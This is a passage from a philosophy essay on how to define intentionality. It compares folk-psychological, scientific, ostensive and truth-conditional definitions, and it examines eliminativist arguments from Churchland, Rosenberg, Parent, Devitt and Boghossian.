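But defining beliefs by folk psychology makes their existence depend on whether that theory is roughly right. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, Stich gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that it isn't. Psychologists have found that many people judge how objects move by a tacit physics closer to medieval impetus theory than to Newton's. They get around well enough with it, so perhaps people also get by with a badly mistaken psychology. Eliminativists claim both that beliefs and desires will play no part in a mature science of behaviour and that there are no such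 things. Stich says it is far from clear how to argue from the first claim to the second. A related argument is very short if "belief" means whatever fits folk psychology, because if nothing comes close to fitting the theory, it follows that there are no beliefs.

### What scientists posit, and what explains success

We could define intentionality using the sciences of the mind instead of common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes a mental representation as, arguably, "in the first instance a theoretical construct of cognitive science". Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that cognitive scientists want to know how a human, an animal or an artificial system manages a task. To explain this, they often posit things inside the system that stand for other things, usually outside it. By this definition, a state would have intentionality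 if the best science of the system posits it as a representation.

Defining intentionality by a scientific theory includes early vision, which folk psychology left out. But it might exclude the vivid red people notice when they look at a tomato, because scientists might be able to explain how people pick ripe tomatoes with only a state that tracks how the skin reflects light.

The definition also depends partly on what scientists call a representation. Machine learning researchers already use that word for the Paris activity, often because of a correlation alone, so following their usage would make it trivial that the activity is about something. A careful defender would count only posits that really stand for something, but "stand for" is another way of saying "about", the word we wanted to define. The definition needs some account of what standing for something contributes to a scientific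 explanation.

The most obvious thing for a theory of intentionality to explain is successful behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how researchers look for a part of the system that tracks some external thing relevant to the task, then hope to explain how using this internal stand-in leads the system to behave in ways suited to the external thing. We can turn this strategy into a definition, on which an internal state is about a thing if the correspondence between them explains why the system succeeds in dealing with that thing.

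A desert ant that has wandered far from its nest in search of food, for example, walks back in a nearly straight line because its brain keeps a running record of how far it has gone and in which direction. If an experimenter moves the ant ten metres east, it walks the same distance and direction it would have walked otherwise, and ends up about ten metres east of the nest. The correspondence between the record and the nest's position explains why the ant normally gets home, and the mismatch explains why the displaced ant doesn't, without relying on anything the ant notices in itself.

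The condition also includes the metal strip in an old thermostat, whose bending corresponds to the temperature and explains why the room stays warm. A defender can accept this or add conditions to exclude it, as Nicholas Shea does. The condition excludes idle thoughts, because someone who wonders for a moment what Pegasus ate and never thinks of it again has not succeeded at anything. Success also doesn't require accuracy. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong that there is a fox, but it survives because of this habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge makes an objection of this kind to theories that identify accuracy with fulfilling a biological function. He regards fulfilling such a function as only practical success.

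### What a wrong theory costs

Mendelovici's complaint that theoretical definitions include too much matters most if the theory is wrong. The word "intentionality" may then refer to nothing, or to "something completely different", in Stratman's phrase, from the feature Mendelovici points to. If intentionality is by definition a relation to a proposition, and there are no propositions, then nobody has ever had a thought about Paris in that sense of "about". Suppose instead that we define intentionality as whatever explains successful behaviour, and this turns out to be tracking. If Mendelovici is right that tracking can't account for the red we notice in a tomato, then we have discovered something real, but it isn't the feature she means by "intentionality". She calls these tracking states "TR-representations".

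Defining intentionality by a theory lets us apply the definition to animals and machines. Using the definition by success, we can tell whether the ant's record is about the nest as soon as the experiment is over, while under Mendelovici's definition we first need a theory of the examples. Both sides eventually need a theory to classify the ant. If Mendelovici's theory turns out to be wrong, she can replace it and still mean the same thing by "intentionality", but someone who made the theory part of the definition has to give the word a new meaning or stop using it.

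A theoretical definition could still fail as an account of what people ordinarily mean. Stich doubts that ordinary concepts have exact conditions. Work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggests that people often classify things by their resemblance to typical cases. An emu counts as a bird although it neither flies nor sings. In 1992, nobody had systematically studied whether "believes that" works the same way, but Stich thought the safest bet was that it has no exact conditions. If so, anyone who proposes an exact condition for intentionality is partly deciding how to use the word. That can be a good decision, but its author should defend it by showing what it helps us find out.

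### Disagreeing about a word

Two biologists could agree on every fact about the ant and still disagree about whether its record is about the nest. One who defines intentionality by success would say that it is, while one who uses Rosenberg's test would say that it isn't, because nothing in the ant makes "the nest" a better description than "the place where this walk began".

A good way to find out whether they really disagree is to have them say what they mean without the disputed word, "about". David Chalmers calls this the method of elimination. The first biologist says that the match between the record and the nest's position explains how the ant gets home, and the second agrees. The second says that the record doesn't distinguish the nest from the starting point, and the first agrees, so they disagree only over how to use the word "about".

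Suppose somebody moves the nest while the ant is away. If one biologist expects the ant to walk to the new site and the other expects it to walk to the old one, they have a real disagreement, and they can settle it by watching the ant. The method also has to cover synonyms, because a dispute over the word "about" can easily continue as a dispute over "represents".

Some disagreements are real even though no experiment on the ant would settle them. A third biologist might say that the record isn't about anything because the ant isn't conscious. If she only means that she reserves the word "about" for conscious states, the dispute is verbal again. But she might think that the feature people notice in their own thoughts is a form of consciousness, while the first biologist thinks it is a form of tracking. They would then disagree about human minds, even if they stopped using the word.

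Philosophers' disputes can be hard to sort in this way. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, lists her agreements with David Papineau. Both think that sensory experiences are states of the subject that don't consist in relations to anything outside, and that their conscious features alone don't give them truth conditions. But Papineau denies that experiences are essentially representational in any interesting sense, while Mendelovici holds that they are representational. They seem to disagree about more than the word "representational", though their agreement on so much can make the dispute look verbal. Papineau thinks the conscious side of seeing a tomato consists in qualities that the perceiver really has. On Mendelovici's theory, as *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* describes it, redness is a quality that neither the tomato, the perceiver, nor anything else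 has, so they can't both be right.

When a dispute turns out to be verbal, it helps to use a separate word for each meaning. *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality* (Steiner 2019) gives one label to the property of being directed at an object and another to the property of having a content. Hutto and Satne could then say that simple organisms have the first property without the second. Rosenberg would have to explain what is wrong with that claim, and repeating his test wouldn't be enough. He argues that being directed at something requires the possibility of error, and that error requires something false.

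People can define intentionality as they choose, as long as they don't establish a result with one definition and then draw a conclusion that needs another. A researcher might show that the Paris activity explains a model's success in answering questions about France, call it intentional for that reason, and then infer that the model has thoughts about Paris as people do. Her experiment supports the first claim, but the inference also needs the premise that whatever explains success in this way is the same feature people notice in their own thoughts, and she hasn't tested that.

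## Whether the definitions presuppose truth and reference

Rosenberg states his test for content in terms of truth, whereas Mendelovici's definition mentions neither truth nor reference. But she can't state it without words such as "the feature", and a critic can point out that those words must refer to something for the definition to work.

This criticism confuses whether a definition makes truth and reference part of what intentionality is with whether people have to assume that something refers to use the definition. Someone who defines "silence" aloud has to make a noise, but noise isn't part of what silence is. Similarly, people might need reference to define intentionality even if intentionality itself doesn't involve reference.

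### Content as a truth condition

In "The Status of Content" (1990), the philosopher Paul Boghossian discusses people who deny that anything has content. According to a review of his collection *Content and Justification*, he takes one version of their view to imply that every sentence of the form "*S* has truth-condition *p*" is false, and he argues that the view is incoherent. To get from "nothing has content" to "nothing has a truth condition", one has to assume that whatever has a truth condition has a content. The simplest reason to assume this is that having the one just is having the other:

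*s* has a content = there is a *p* such that *s* has the truth condition that *p*

Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, rejects the charge of incoherence, but he too describes the dispute as one about truth-conditional content.

There are good reasons to hold this view. Boghossian once argued that if the word "green" means green, it follows immediately that the word applies correctly to green things and not to others. He later allowed that "correctly" may just mean "truly" here. For example, a person who means addition by "+" says something true about 68 + 57 only if she says "125". Beliefs seem to work the same way. Suppose Ava believes there is milk in the fridge. If nothing about the fridge could make her belief true or false, it would be hard to say what she believed.

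People can hold this view while disagreeing about what contents are. The encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental* lists several accounts of propositions, including sets of possible worlds, sets of synonymous sentences, and structures with individuals and properties as parts. On all of these accounts, propositions determine truth conditions. The entry notes that some states, such as desiring to visit Paris, seem to have contents that aren't propositions. Papineau's version covers desires by using "truth condition" broadly. In a passage from his 2021 book that Mendelovici quotes, Papineau compares having a content to drawing a line between the possibilities that fit a state and those that don't. Ava's desire for milk, for example, separates the possibilities in which she gets milk from those in which she doesn't.

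Sorting possibilities by whether a thought is true in them can't distinguish every pair of thoughts. It is true in every possibility that 2 + 2 = 4 and that seven is prime, yet someone can think one without thinking the other. A defender of this approach could use finer-grained truth conditions that mention the numbers two and seven. That seems reasonable, but then the two thoughts differ in something other than the possibilities they rule out.

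### What we think, and what would make it true

Mendelovici holds that philosophers have used "content" for two roles that the same thing might not fill. In what Bourget and Mendelovici call its cognitive role, content is what a person thinks or experiences, which a cartoonist would draw in a thought bubble. The person reasons from it, and it guides what she does. A content may also set a condition that the world must meet for the thought to be true, which they call the alethic role, from the Greek for truth.

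Mendelovici defines intentionality by pointing to what people notice when they think and perceive, so contents play the cognitive role by definition. Her definition leaves open whether they also play the alethic role. She grants that the two roles seem to go together, since a state that presents things as being a certain way might naturally be accurate or inaccurate, but she thinks it takes an argument to show that they do.

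Mendelovici's *Immediate and reflective senses* gives an example of Bourget's that makes it easier to separate what a person is aware of when she thinks from what would make her thought true. When people think about a large number such as 8,346,182, they are immediately aware of something like the numeral, perhaps with a rough sense of its size. They could have the same awareness if the numeral stood for a different number. It is obvious that 70 × 100 = 7000, but much less obvious when the same equation is written in binary. So a person's immediate awareness doesn't seem to settle, by itself, which number must have which properties for her thought to be true. That also depends on her understanding of the numeral, which she can call up if she reflects.

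A believer in truth-conditional content can give the obvious answer that the numeral is a vehicle. The thought's content concerns the number, and the person is also aware of the vehicle. On this view, the example shows only that people can be aware of vehicles. This is plausible for numerals, which we know to be symbols. It is less obviously right for someone who sees a yellow ball, because she doesn't seem to be aware of any symbol for a ball.

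### Contents as aspects of a state

Mendelovici favours the aspect view, on which a content is a feature of the state that has it. When a person thinks of Paris, the content is a feature of the state they are in, roughly as a limp is a way of walking rather than a separate object the walker is related to. She rejects the view that contents are things outside the mind. If they were, it would be natural to expect truth and reference to come with them, since a thought that contained Paris itself could hardly fail to refer to Paris.

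Santa Claus is the best case for the aspect view, since he doesn't exist and so can't be related to anyone. One could say that people who think about him are instead related to an abstract object, such as a cluster of properties that nobody has. But in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, Mentalicus, who defends the aspect view, says it is mysterious how being related to an object outside space and time could make anyone think about it. Other relations don't do this. Living on the same planet as Justin Bieber, for example, doesn't make you think about him. On the aspect view, thoughts about Santa Claus and Pegasus differ in the way a limp differs from a skip, because the states themselves are different.

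Abstractus raises an old problem for this view. Someone who sees a blue triangle next to a red square and someone who sees a red triangle next to a blue square are both in states with a bluish, a reddish, a triangular and a square aspect. We can't tell from a list of these aspects which colour goes with which shape. Mentalicus answers that every theory has to explain how the parts of a content fit together, including theories on which contents are propositions. That's fair, but it means the comparison with a limp applies only to the simplest contents.

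The aspect view also makes contents private, because each person's state has its own features. Two people who disagree about whether grass is green have separate contents of the same type, just as two men with the same type of limp each have their own limp.

### Truth as a match

Since the aspect view doesn't say what makes a thought true, Mendelovici adds a separate account, on which a thought is true if the world matches its content. People decide what counts as a match, usually without noticing, because they are disposed to accept some standards and not others. Thus the truth condition depends on both the content *c* and the accepted standard *K*:

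*s* is true if and only if the world matches *c* in the respects that *K* requires

The London Underground map shows why the standard matters. It gets the order of the stations right but the distances between them badly wrong. Passengers don't call it false, because they take it to be about the order. If someone took it to show distances, the same map would have a different truth condition. For perception, Mentalicus suggests as a first attempt that we expect the world to have the same qualities as our experiences, except for being mental.

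On this account, thoughts about Santa Claus fail to refer because nothing matches their content, but that content is the same as it would be if he existed.

Suppose a woman sees an apple as having a simple redness that Mendelovici thinks nothing has, but on reflection she understands redness as a disposition to cause such experiences. Mendelovici holds that her experience is inaccurate judged by what she is immediately aware of, but accurate judged by what she understands on reflection. A theorist who identifies each content with a single truth condition would have to treat these as two contents.

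### The brain in a vat

Mendelovici compares her account with Papineau's using the case of a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat while a computer supplies its experiences. Papineau thinks that an experience gets its truth condition from what it correlates with. The brain's experience of a yellow ball correlates with a state of the computer, so on his account the experience is generally true. Mendelovici replies that this wouldn't reassure a brain worried about being in a vat, because it wants to know whether there is a ball and whether the world is as it appears. On her account, the brain is reliably wrong if the computer is running well.

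She adds a case in which the correlation is missing. A swamp person comes into existence by chance, with all the internal states of someone who has lived a normal life. Theories that rely on a state's history imply that this person's experiences have no truth conditions. But the swamp person would wonder whether things are as they seem, as anyone might, and it's hard to believe that lacking a past makes the question empty.

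Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, shares Mendelovici's intuition about the brain but not her explanation of it. He grants that experience has structure, with elements that cohere as objects do. The experience of seeing a yellow ball has something ball-like in it, whether or not there is a ball. He doesn't mind calling this structure "intentionality", but he thinks that Mendelovici has described only the vehicle, which is "representationally dumb", and that nothing she has said explains why it should represent anything about what lies beyond it.

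He also asks what it means for the world to match an experience. If it means resembling the experience, he doesn't see how anything outside the mind could resemble a quality of experience. One could instead say that an experience of a yellow ball is true when something has the power to cause such experiences. But the computer has that power, so the brain's experience would be true, and Mendelovici wanted it to be false.

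Mendelovici had already raised much of this difficulty in the essay to which Papineau was replying. She compares experience to a film playing in the head. Nothing in the film can specify how the world has to correspond to it, because any instruction would be "just more movie". She suggests that people may be able to refer directly to their own experiences, to the contents of those experiences, and to how these are alike or different, and then use them to specify what the world would have to be like. She admits that it remains to be seen whether they can do this.

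Papineau's objection seems strong to me. A defender of matching could try to avoid his complaint about resemblance by requiring only that the world share the experience's structure. If the brain sees three balls in a row, there must be three things in some corresponding order. But a computer that simulates three balls probably contains three records in a corresponding order, so the brain would again be right. To get the result she wants, Mendelovici needs the world to share more than structure, and she hasn't explained how it could. Papineau still needs to explain why the brain is mistaken. He says theories like his can do this, and the earlier life of a brain that once had a body might explain why its experiences are still about balls. That explanation wouldn't work for a brain that had always been in the vat.

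If Papineau is right, Mendelovici loses her account of truth but can keep her definition of intentionality, which doesn't imply that intentional states have truth conditions. As a result, less follows from calling a state intentional. Even if a researcher showed that the Paris activity has the feature Mendelovici points to, the researcher would still have to show that the activity could be right or wrong about Paris.

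### Being directed at something and having a content

Steiner instead distinguishes intentionality-T from intentionality-C. A state has intentionality-T if it is directed at a target, which may be an object, a property or a state of affairs. It has intentionality-C if it has a content, which philosophers usually define by conditions of truth, satisfaction or accuracy. He separates both from reference, which is a real relation and so requires that the things it relates exist. A thought about the Fountain of Youth has a target, but it doesn't refer to anything.

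Directedness and content often go together, as they do in any sentence. They are still different, because two sentences can be about the same object and have different contents, as "Paris is large" and "Paris is in France" do. Some philosophers hold that an emotion can be directed at an object without having a content. On this view, a man who loves Eleni has a state directed at her that doesn't represent anything as being true. Steiner thinks there can also be content without directedness. Clear examples of this are harder to find, because he allows a state of affairs to be a target. "It is raining" doesn't pick out an object, but one could say that it is directed at the state of affairs that it is raining.

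Many philosophers would deny that a state can be directed at something without having a content. They argue that we are always directed at a thing in a particular way, as when someone thinks of Venus as the Morning Star and not as the Evening Star, and a content seems to be what specifies that way. Steiner answers that an animal's activities and goals can give it a perspective on things. A cat treats a mouse as prey, while a child might treat the same mouse as a pet, and neither has to represent the claim that it is prey or a pet. This covers differences that show up in behaviour. It is less clear that it could cover the Venus example, since both ways of thinking of the planet might lead someone to point a telescope at the same spot. Steiner acknowledges that theories like his still have to meet this challenge.

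Steiner and Mendelovici both separate things that the truth-conditional view joins, but his two properties don't correspond to her two roles. What she calls a content may have no truth condition, in which case it doesn't give a state intentionality-C. Such a content also doesn't obviously give the state intentionality-T, because he says that a state's target is not a component of the state, while her contents are features of the state. Whether her contents involve directedness depends on whether seeming to point outwards is enough for being directed at something, which she and Papineau disagree about.

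The definitions give different results for some ordinary states. Suppose Ava believes that there is milk in the fridge, on one day when there is and on another when there isn't. Suppose also that a child thinks Santa Claus is jolly, and that someone feels a melancholy that isn't about anything in particular. In the first column of the table, a state counts as intentional only if it has a truth condition and the names in it refer.

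| State | Truth-and-reference definition | Ostensive definition | Directed at something | Has a content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief about the milk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False belief about the milk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thought that Santa Claus is jolly | No, unless the name works as a description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Melancholy about nothing | No | Depends on what the feature turns out to be | No | No |

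Ava's belief has content even though it is mistaken. A false belief has a truth condition that is not met. The words "milk" and "fridge" also keep their meaning when there is no milk in the fridge.

A definition that mentions reference risks excluding the child's thought that Santa Claus is jolly. If a name contributes only the thing it refers to, "Santa Claus" contributes nothing, and the thought has no complete truth condition. Abstractus avoids this by treating such names as descriptions. The child is then thinking, roughly, that someone who wears red and brings presents at Christmas is jolly, which has a truth condition even if no one fits the description. A philosopher could also drop the requirement that names refer and keep only the truth condition. Either way, she would be adjusting the definition to keep an example she already counted as intentional, which is some evidence that the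 example has more authority than the definition.

Melancholy is harder to classify. Few people would use it as a paradigm case, but it might still share the nature of the paradigm cases. On Mendelovici's theory it does, because moods represent emotional qualities that nothing actually has. If representing such a quality is enough for having a target and an accuracy condition, her theory would change both of Steiner's answers to "yes". In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Woodward finds this view of moods hard to accept, since it implies that what grief feels like is only the representation of a quality that no one has ever had. Someone who shares his doubt can still use Mendelovici's definition and leave moods out.

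### Whether pointing already uses reference

Using these definitions may still require reference. Mendelovici says that intentionality is "the feature" that people notice in certain cases. Her definition succeeds only if those words pick out a feature, and to pick something out is to refer to it. A critic may therefore argue that anyone who defines intentionality by pointing to examples has already assumed that something refers. If reference is a kind of intentionality, that person has assumed that there is intentionality before saying what it is.

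The first step is right, but it applies to every definition. A chemist who defines "acid" also uses words that she takes to refer, and so does a philosopher who defines intentionality as whatever explains successful behaviour. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a theoretical definition to an ostensive one. It also doesn't show that reference is part of intentionality, since the chemist's definition uses words that refer and reference is not part of what an acid is.

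Presupposing reference causes a particular difficulty for Mendelovici, because she allows that a person could have thoughts with contents even if none of those thoughts referred to anything. If no one's thoughts referred to anything, the words in her definition wouldn't either. Abstractus makes a similar objection to her account of truth. He says people can't establish what their thoughts refer to by accepting a standard unless they can already refer to something, if only the standard itself.

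Mentalicus answers that people may be able to refer directly to their own contents and the features of those contents, without establishing anything first. If so, the definition is in a better position than most, because each person uses it to pick out a feature of her own mind, which is the kind of thing Mentalicus thinks she can refer to directly. But the definition is phrased in terms of what "we" notice, and nobody is directly aware of another person's mind, so each of us would have to mean the feature she notices and whatever resembles it in others. Mendelovici suggests that we can refer directly to some similarity relations among our own experiences, but getting from there to a similarity between one person's experience and another's would take a further step.

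Another reply is that the critic has asked too much of the word "refer". On a deflationary view, there is no deep relation between words and things for a theory to discover. To understand reference, we only need to accept statements such as these:

"Paris" refers to Paris.

"Intentionality" refers to intentionality.

If reference is nothing more than this, someone who uses Mendelovici's definition assumes very little, and certainly not that a theory of mental content is true. Some philosophers make a similar proposal about truth. *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad*, for example, argues that one can consistently call sentences about meaning and the mind true while denying that there are any contents.

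But the deflationary statements don't help somebody who doesn't yet understand the word. A person who has never heard the word "glub" learns nothing from being told that "glub" refers to glubs. A definition by example is supposed to give a word its use, so it must do something these statements don't.

A deflationist can say that an ostensive definition works by training. People hear the word "intentionality" with a few examples, then apply it to new cases and mostly agree. We can describe this without mentioning reference. Once the word is in use, the statement that "intentionality" refers to intentionality is trivial. I think this answers the critic, because people can use an ostensive definition without first assuming a substantial relation of reference.

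Two people can each say, correctly as she understands the word, that "intentionality" refers to intentionality without meaning the same thing by it. For example, they may agree about all the examples used to define the word but disagree about whether it applies to a melancholy mood.

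## Whether one can deny that anything has intentionality

People who disagree about whether a melancholy mood is intentional usually agree that many other states are. Eliminativists dispute even that, though they differ over how much they deny.

### Denying beliefs and denying all content

In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that there are no beliefs or desires, because they are posits of folk psychology and folk psychology is false. Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, restates the case with some history. People predict quite well what a few companions nearby will do in the next few minutes, and hunters in the Pleistocene presumably did too. The predictions get worse when the people are more numerous or more distant in space or time, and nobody has improved them much in thousands of years. Rosenberg thinks people kept folk psychology because they had no other theory, as astronomers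 kept Ptolemy's epicycles until they had a theory that predicted better.

This underrates how well folk psychology predicts behavior. If two friends agree by email to meet under a station clock in Lisbon in March, anyone who reads the emails can predict where both will be that day. No neuroscientist could make that prediction by studying their brains. Still, a theory can predict well while being wrong about what exists, as Ptolemy's astronomy did.

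Rosenberg denies that there are beliefs and desires, and also that anything has content, so on his view no thought or sentence is about anything. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Veit (2022) defends this position, which he calls global content eliminativism. He points out that someone who accepts only Churchland's claim can still hold that sentences have content, for example because a community's shared practices give them content.

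Whether she can stop there depends on why she denied that there are beliefs. A poor record of prediction counts only against folk psychology, so it gives her no reason to doubt that the word "Paris" is about Paris. But Rosenberg's argument about the currawong may also apply to words. If nothing in a man's history determines whether his thought is about crows or about crows-or-currawongs, a community's history may not determine what the word "crow" is about either. In a passage that Rosenberg quotes, Boghossian wrote that the best arguments against mental content are arguments against content of any kind, so they threaten language just as much.

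The reverse inference, from "nothing has content" to "there are no beliefs", also needs a premise, namely that a state without a truth condition wouldn't be a belief. Most people in the debate accept this premise, but Devitt mentions that someone could refuse to accept it on the ground that we have to investigate beliefs to discover what they are like.

Veit thinks eliminativism should be the default, because philosophers have tried for more than forty years to explain content in physical terms and have failed. This failure already worried Devitt in 1990, but he thought the evidence still strongly favoured content, because so much of science and common sense relies on it. Devitt's weighing of the evidence seems better. People failed to explain lightning for far longer than forty years, and they would have been wrong to conclude that it didn't exist.

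### What the denial comes to under each definition

Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, uses the example of lightning to show that beliefs might exist even if folk psychology is largely wrong. The ancient Greeks had a badly mistaken theory of lightning, but lightning exists. They could keep their word for it because, like the speaker who pointed at water, they hadn't defined the word by their theory.

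Someone who defines intentionality by a theory and then denies that anything has it is claiming that nothing meets the theory's condition. How drastic this is depends on the condition. If an intentional state has to play the role that folk psychology gives to beliefs, the denial is roughly Churchland's. If it has to be a relation to a proposition, Mendelovici also denies that there are any. If it only has to correspond to something in a way that explains successful behaviour, the denial is hardly credible, because one would have to say that the ant's record of its journey doesn't help to explain how it gets home. Rosenberg believes in intentionality by this last definition, since he accepts that neuroscientists have found states in rats' brains that correlate with the animals' surroundings and guide what they do, and denies only that these states have content.

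Under the ostensive definition, an eliminativist can say either that the examples share no noticeable feature or that the feature they share isn't aboutness. Rosenberg argues for both. He doubts that any distinctive feeling accompanies a thought about something. If there is none, "intentionality" in Mendelovici's sense refers to nothing. He adds that if there is such a feeling, people have only learned to interpret it as aboutness, much as they learn from other experiences to connect a pain with an injured foot. In that case, her term refers to the feeling, and he could accept that intentionality so defined exists.

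### Whether introspection can refute the denial

Rosenberg grants that everyone, eliminativists included, feels that thoughts represent things, but he denies that this feeling is evidence that they do. Physical objects also look coloured, but he thinks science has shown that they aren't. He even allows that the illusion of content was very useful, because it helped our ancestors cooperate on the African savannah when they were near the bottom of the food chain.

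The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson think that anyone can notice content directly, and they offer a demonstration. It works only once per person, and it works best if somebody else reads this aloud:

dogs dogs dog dog dogs

Most people who first hear "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" hear a meaningless string of noises. They then learn that "to dog" can mean to follow or hunt, so "dogs dogs dog" can mean dogs that other dogs follow. The whole string is a sentence meaning that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. When people hear the same noises again, the experience is different. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the second experience has a content that the first lacked, and that the listener can tell.

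Rosenberg asks the listener to look again at what the second hearing added. One series of mental images or inner words ran through her mind during the first hearing, and a different series, perhaps including some dogs running in a line, during the second. He finds no other difference, and concludes that the second hearing added more imagery but no aboutness. He suggests trying the same exercise with "Visiting relatives can be boring". A listener who switches between its two readings may picture herself on a train to her aunt's house and then picture her aunt at the door.

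An obvious reply is that these are images *of* something, so if the second hearing adds an image of dogs, it adds something about dogs. Rosenberg answers that any aboutness a sensory image has is arguably non-conceptual, whereas beliefs involve something like words. Philosophers disagree so much about non-conceptual aboutness that he thinks it can't provide strong evidence for content. This would be a fair answer to someone trying to prove that there are beliefs, but it is a weak defence of the claim that nothing has content, because non-conceptual content would still be content.

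Images also seem too coarse to account for understanding. Someone who hears "The dogs aren't chasing the cat" may well picture dogs chasing a cat, just as she would without the "not", yet she doesn't confuse the two sentences. Rosenberg can say that she also hears an inner "not", since he allows for inner tokens other than images. But a person who knew no English could have the same sound in his head and lack the tendency to draw the right conclusions from it. Rosenberg would probably say that this tendency is the difference between them. He remarks that when the same inner sounds lead to different behaviour, people attribute different contents, which suggests to him that the content was never in the experience.

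The exercise also can't show whether Rosenberg or Mendelovici is right, because they agree about what the listener notices. Rosenberg describes the difference between the two hearings as more experience, not intentionality. Mendelovici thinks that intentionality is a form of experience, so she can accept that the difference is entirely one of experience and add that the extra experience is the listener's understanding of the sentence.

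Other philosophers have thought introspection settles the debate. William Lycan wrote in 2019, "We know there are propositional attitudes because we introspect them in ourselves." (Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or hoping that something is the case.) Parent quotes this and disagrees in a 2022 draft paper, *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*. He is agnostic about whether eliminativism is true, so he has to resist any quick refutation of it.

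Parent begins with Descartes' argument that if I doubt that I am doubting, then I am doubting, so it seems that I can't rationally doubt it and must be certain of it. The eliminativist can accept that nobody can rationally doubt this, since on her view nobody doubts anything. But she won't accept that anybody is therefore certain of it, because she rejects certainty too. Descartes also held that even if he wasn't really sitting by the fire, it certainly appeared to him that he was. If an appearance is a mental state that represents him as sitting there, then this claim assumes what the eliminativist denies.

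It is still very tempting to say that an appearance which only appears to exist is an appearance all the same. Parent tries to explain the temptation. Suppose that training in English makes a speaker's brain follow this rule:

Given a state that disposes me to say "*p*", enter a state that disposes me to say "It appears to me that *p*".

Heat and flickering light dispose a woman to say "I am sitting by the fire". Her brain detects this disposition, as a metal detector detects a coin, and she becomes disposed to say "It appears to me that I am sitting by the fire". The explanation never mentions a state that represents a fire. When she asks herself whether it really appears to her that way, the same process returns the disposition she already had, so she never finds a mistake, and she feels certain.

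A critic may say that if English speakers all use "it appears to me" in this way, what they say is true by their own conventions. Parent answers that if everyone had agreed to say "Zeus is near" whenever they heard thunder, their agreement would not have made it true. He also thinks an appearance is more than a disposition to speak, because an appearance is by its nature accurate or inaccurate, while a disposition is merely triggered or not.

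Parent shows that introspection doesn't strictly prove that there is content, but it could still be good evidence. He replies that evolution has made introspection reliable about everyday matters such as hunger and where it hurts, and that we have no similar reason to trust it about a philosophical thesis. That seems right about the thesis that mental representations exist. But a person who reports that she is thinking about lunch isn't doing philosophy, and if her report is correct, the thesis follows. So the eliminativist needs to explain such reports at least as well as the ordinary explanation does, and Parent only sketches how. His rule could also describe a language model, which is one more reason not to take a model's reports about how things appear to it at face value.

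### The argument that the denial refutes itself

Many philosophers have thought that they could dismiss eliminativism without considering any evidence. Lynne Rudder Baker called it "cognitive suicide". In the simplest version, which Devitt sets out in order to reject it, the argument has four steps:

1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. So she believes that there are no beliefs.
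3. So there is at least one belief.
4. So eliminativism is incoherent.

Devitt rejects step 2. An eliminativist no longer describes people, including herself, as believing things. Anyone who insists that she must believe what she says is assuming the theory she is arguing against. Churchland made the same point with a parody, in which a defender of vital spirits argues that anyone who denies them must be dead, and so can't be denying anything.

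One can put the argument as a dilemma by asking someone who denies that there are beliefs whether she believes that there are none. If she says yes, she admits to a belief, and if she says no, she seems to abandon her position. Parent points out that she can reject the question, as an atheist might reject the question whether God approves of atheism. She will still answer no if asked whether there are any beliefs.

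But she is doing something when she says this, and if she rejects step 2, she has to explain what. Parent suggests that a speaker affirms a sentence if she is disposed to utter it in normal conditions, meaning the conditions that explain why people go on using the sentence, even if they aren't the most common ones. Similarly, fertilising an egg explains why animals go on producing sperm, although hardly any sperm ever does it. People keep using "There is milk in the fridge" because hearers who act on it often find milk, even if some speakers are lying. This description doesn't mention beliefs, but it is far from a theory of language. Devitt thinks the eliminativist needs to provide such a theory and that in 1990 nobody had come close to producing one. In his view, this makes eliminativism implausible. That is a different objection from incoherence, and the eliminativist could answer it by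 developing such a theory.

Boghossian's argument is harder to escape, because it doesn't mention beliefs. It uses the view that having a content is having a truth condition:

1. Nothing has content.
2. A sentence has content if and only if it has a truth condition.
3. So every sentence of the form "*S* has the truth condition that *p*" is false.
4. But a sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world fails to meet.
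5. So some sentences have truth conditions, and therefore content, which contradicts step 1.

Devitt holds that an eliminativist can refuse step 3. If she rejects truth conditions, she can stop calling sentences true or false and say that the ones she rejects have some other defect. For example, her theory might grade sentences by how well the evidence confirms them, and she could then say that the evidence disconfirms every sentence that ascribes a truth condition. She can still assert whatever she likes, including that there is no content. But she can't state her view fully until she has a way of grading sentences that doesn't tacitly rely on truth.

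### Truth without content

An eliminativist who wants to keep the words "true" and "false" can accept step 3 and reject step 4. To do so she takes the deflationary view of truth that some philosophers take of reference, so that calling a sentence true is just another way of asserting it:

"*p*" is true if and only if *p*

The word "true" is still useful. As Devitt notes, a person who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture is can still endorse it by saying that it is true. Calling a sentence false, in this deflationary sense, is just denying what someone would assert by uttering it. Step 3 then means only that no sentence has a truth condition of the substantial kind that believers in content have in mind, which is consistent with calling sentences false in the deflationary sense.

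Boghossian objects that we need more than deflationary truth to make sense of the claim that a meaningful declarative sentence has no truth condition. Rosenberg answers that Boghossian is too confident that anyone will ever have a good theory of substantial truth, and he mentions the liar paradox. If the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Logicians have worked on such puzzles for over a century without agreeing on a solution. But the paradox doesn't favour the deflationary view, because putting the liar sentence into the formula above produces the same contradiction. At most it shows that nobody should rest a decisive argument on a particular theory of truth.

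Devitt agrees that deflationary truth generates no contradiction, but he thinks it is irrelevant. Calling a sentence false in this sense doesn't explain what is wrong with it, so an eliminativist who uses the word still has to provide the same theory of language as one who doesn't.

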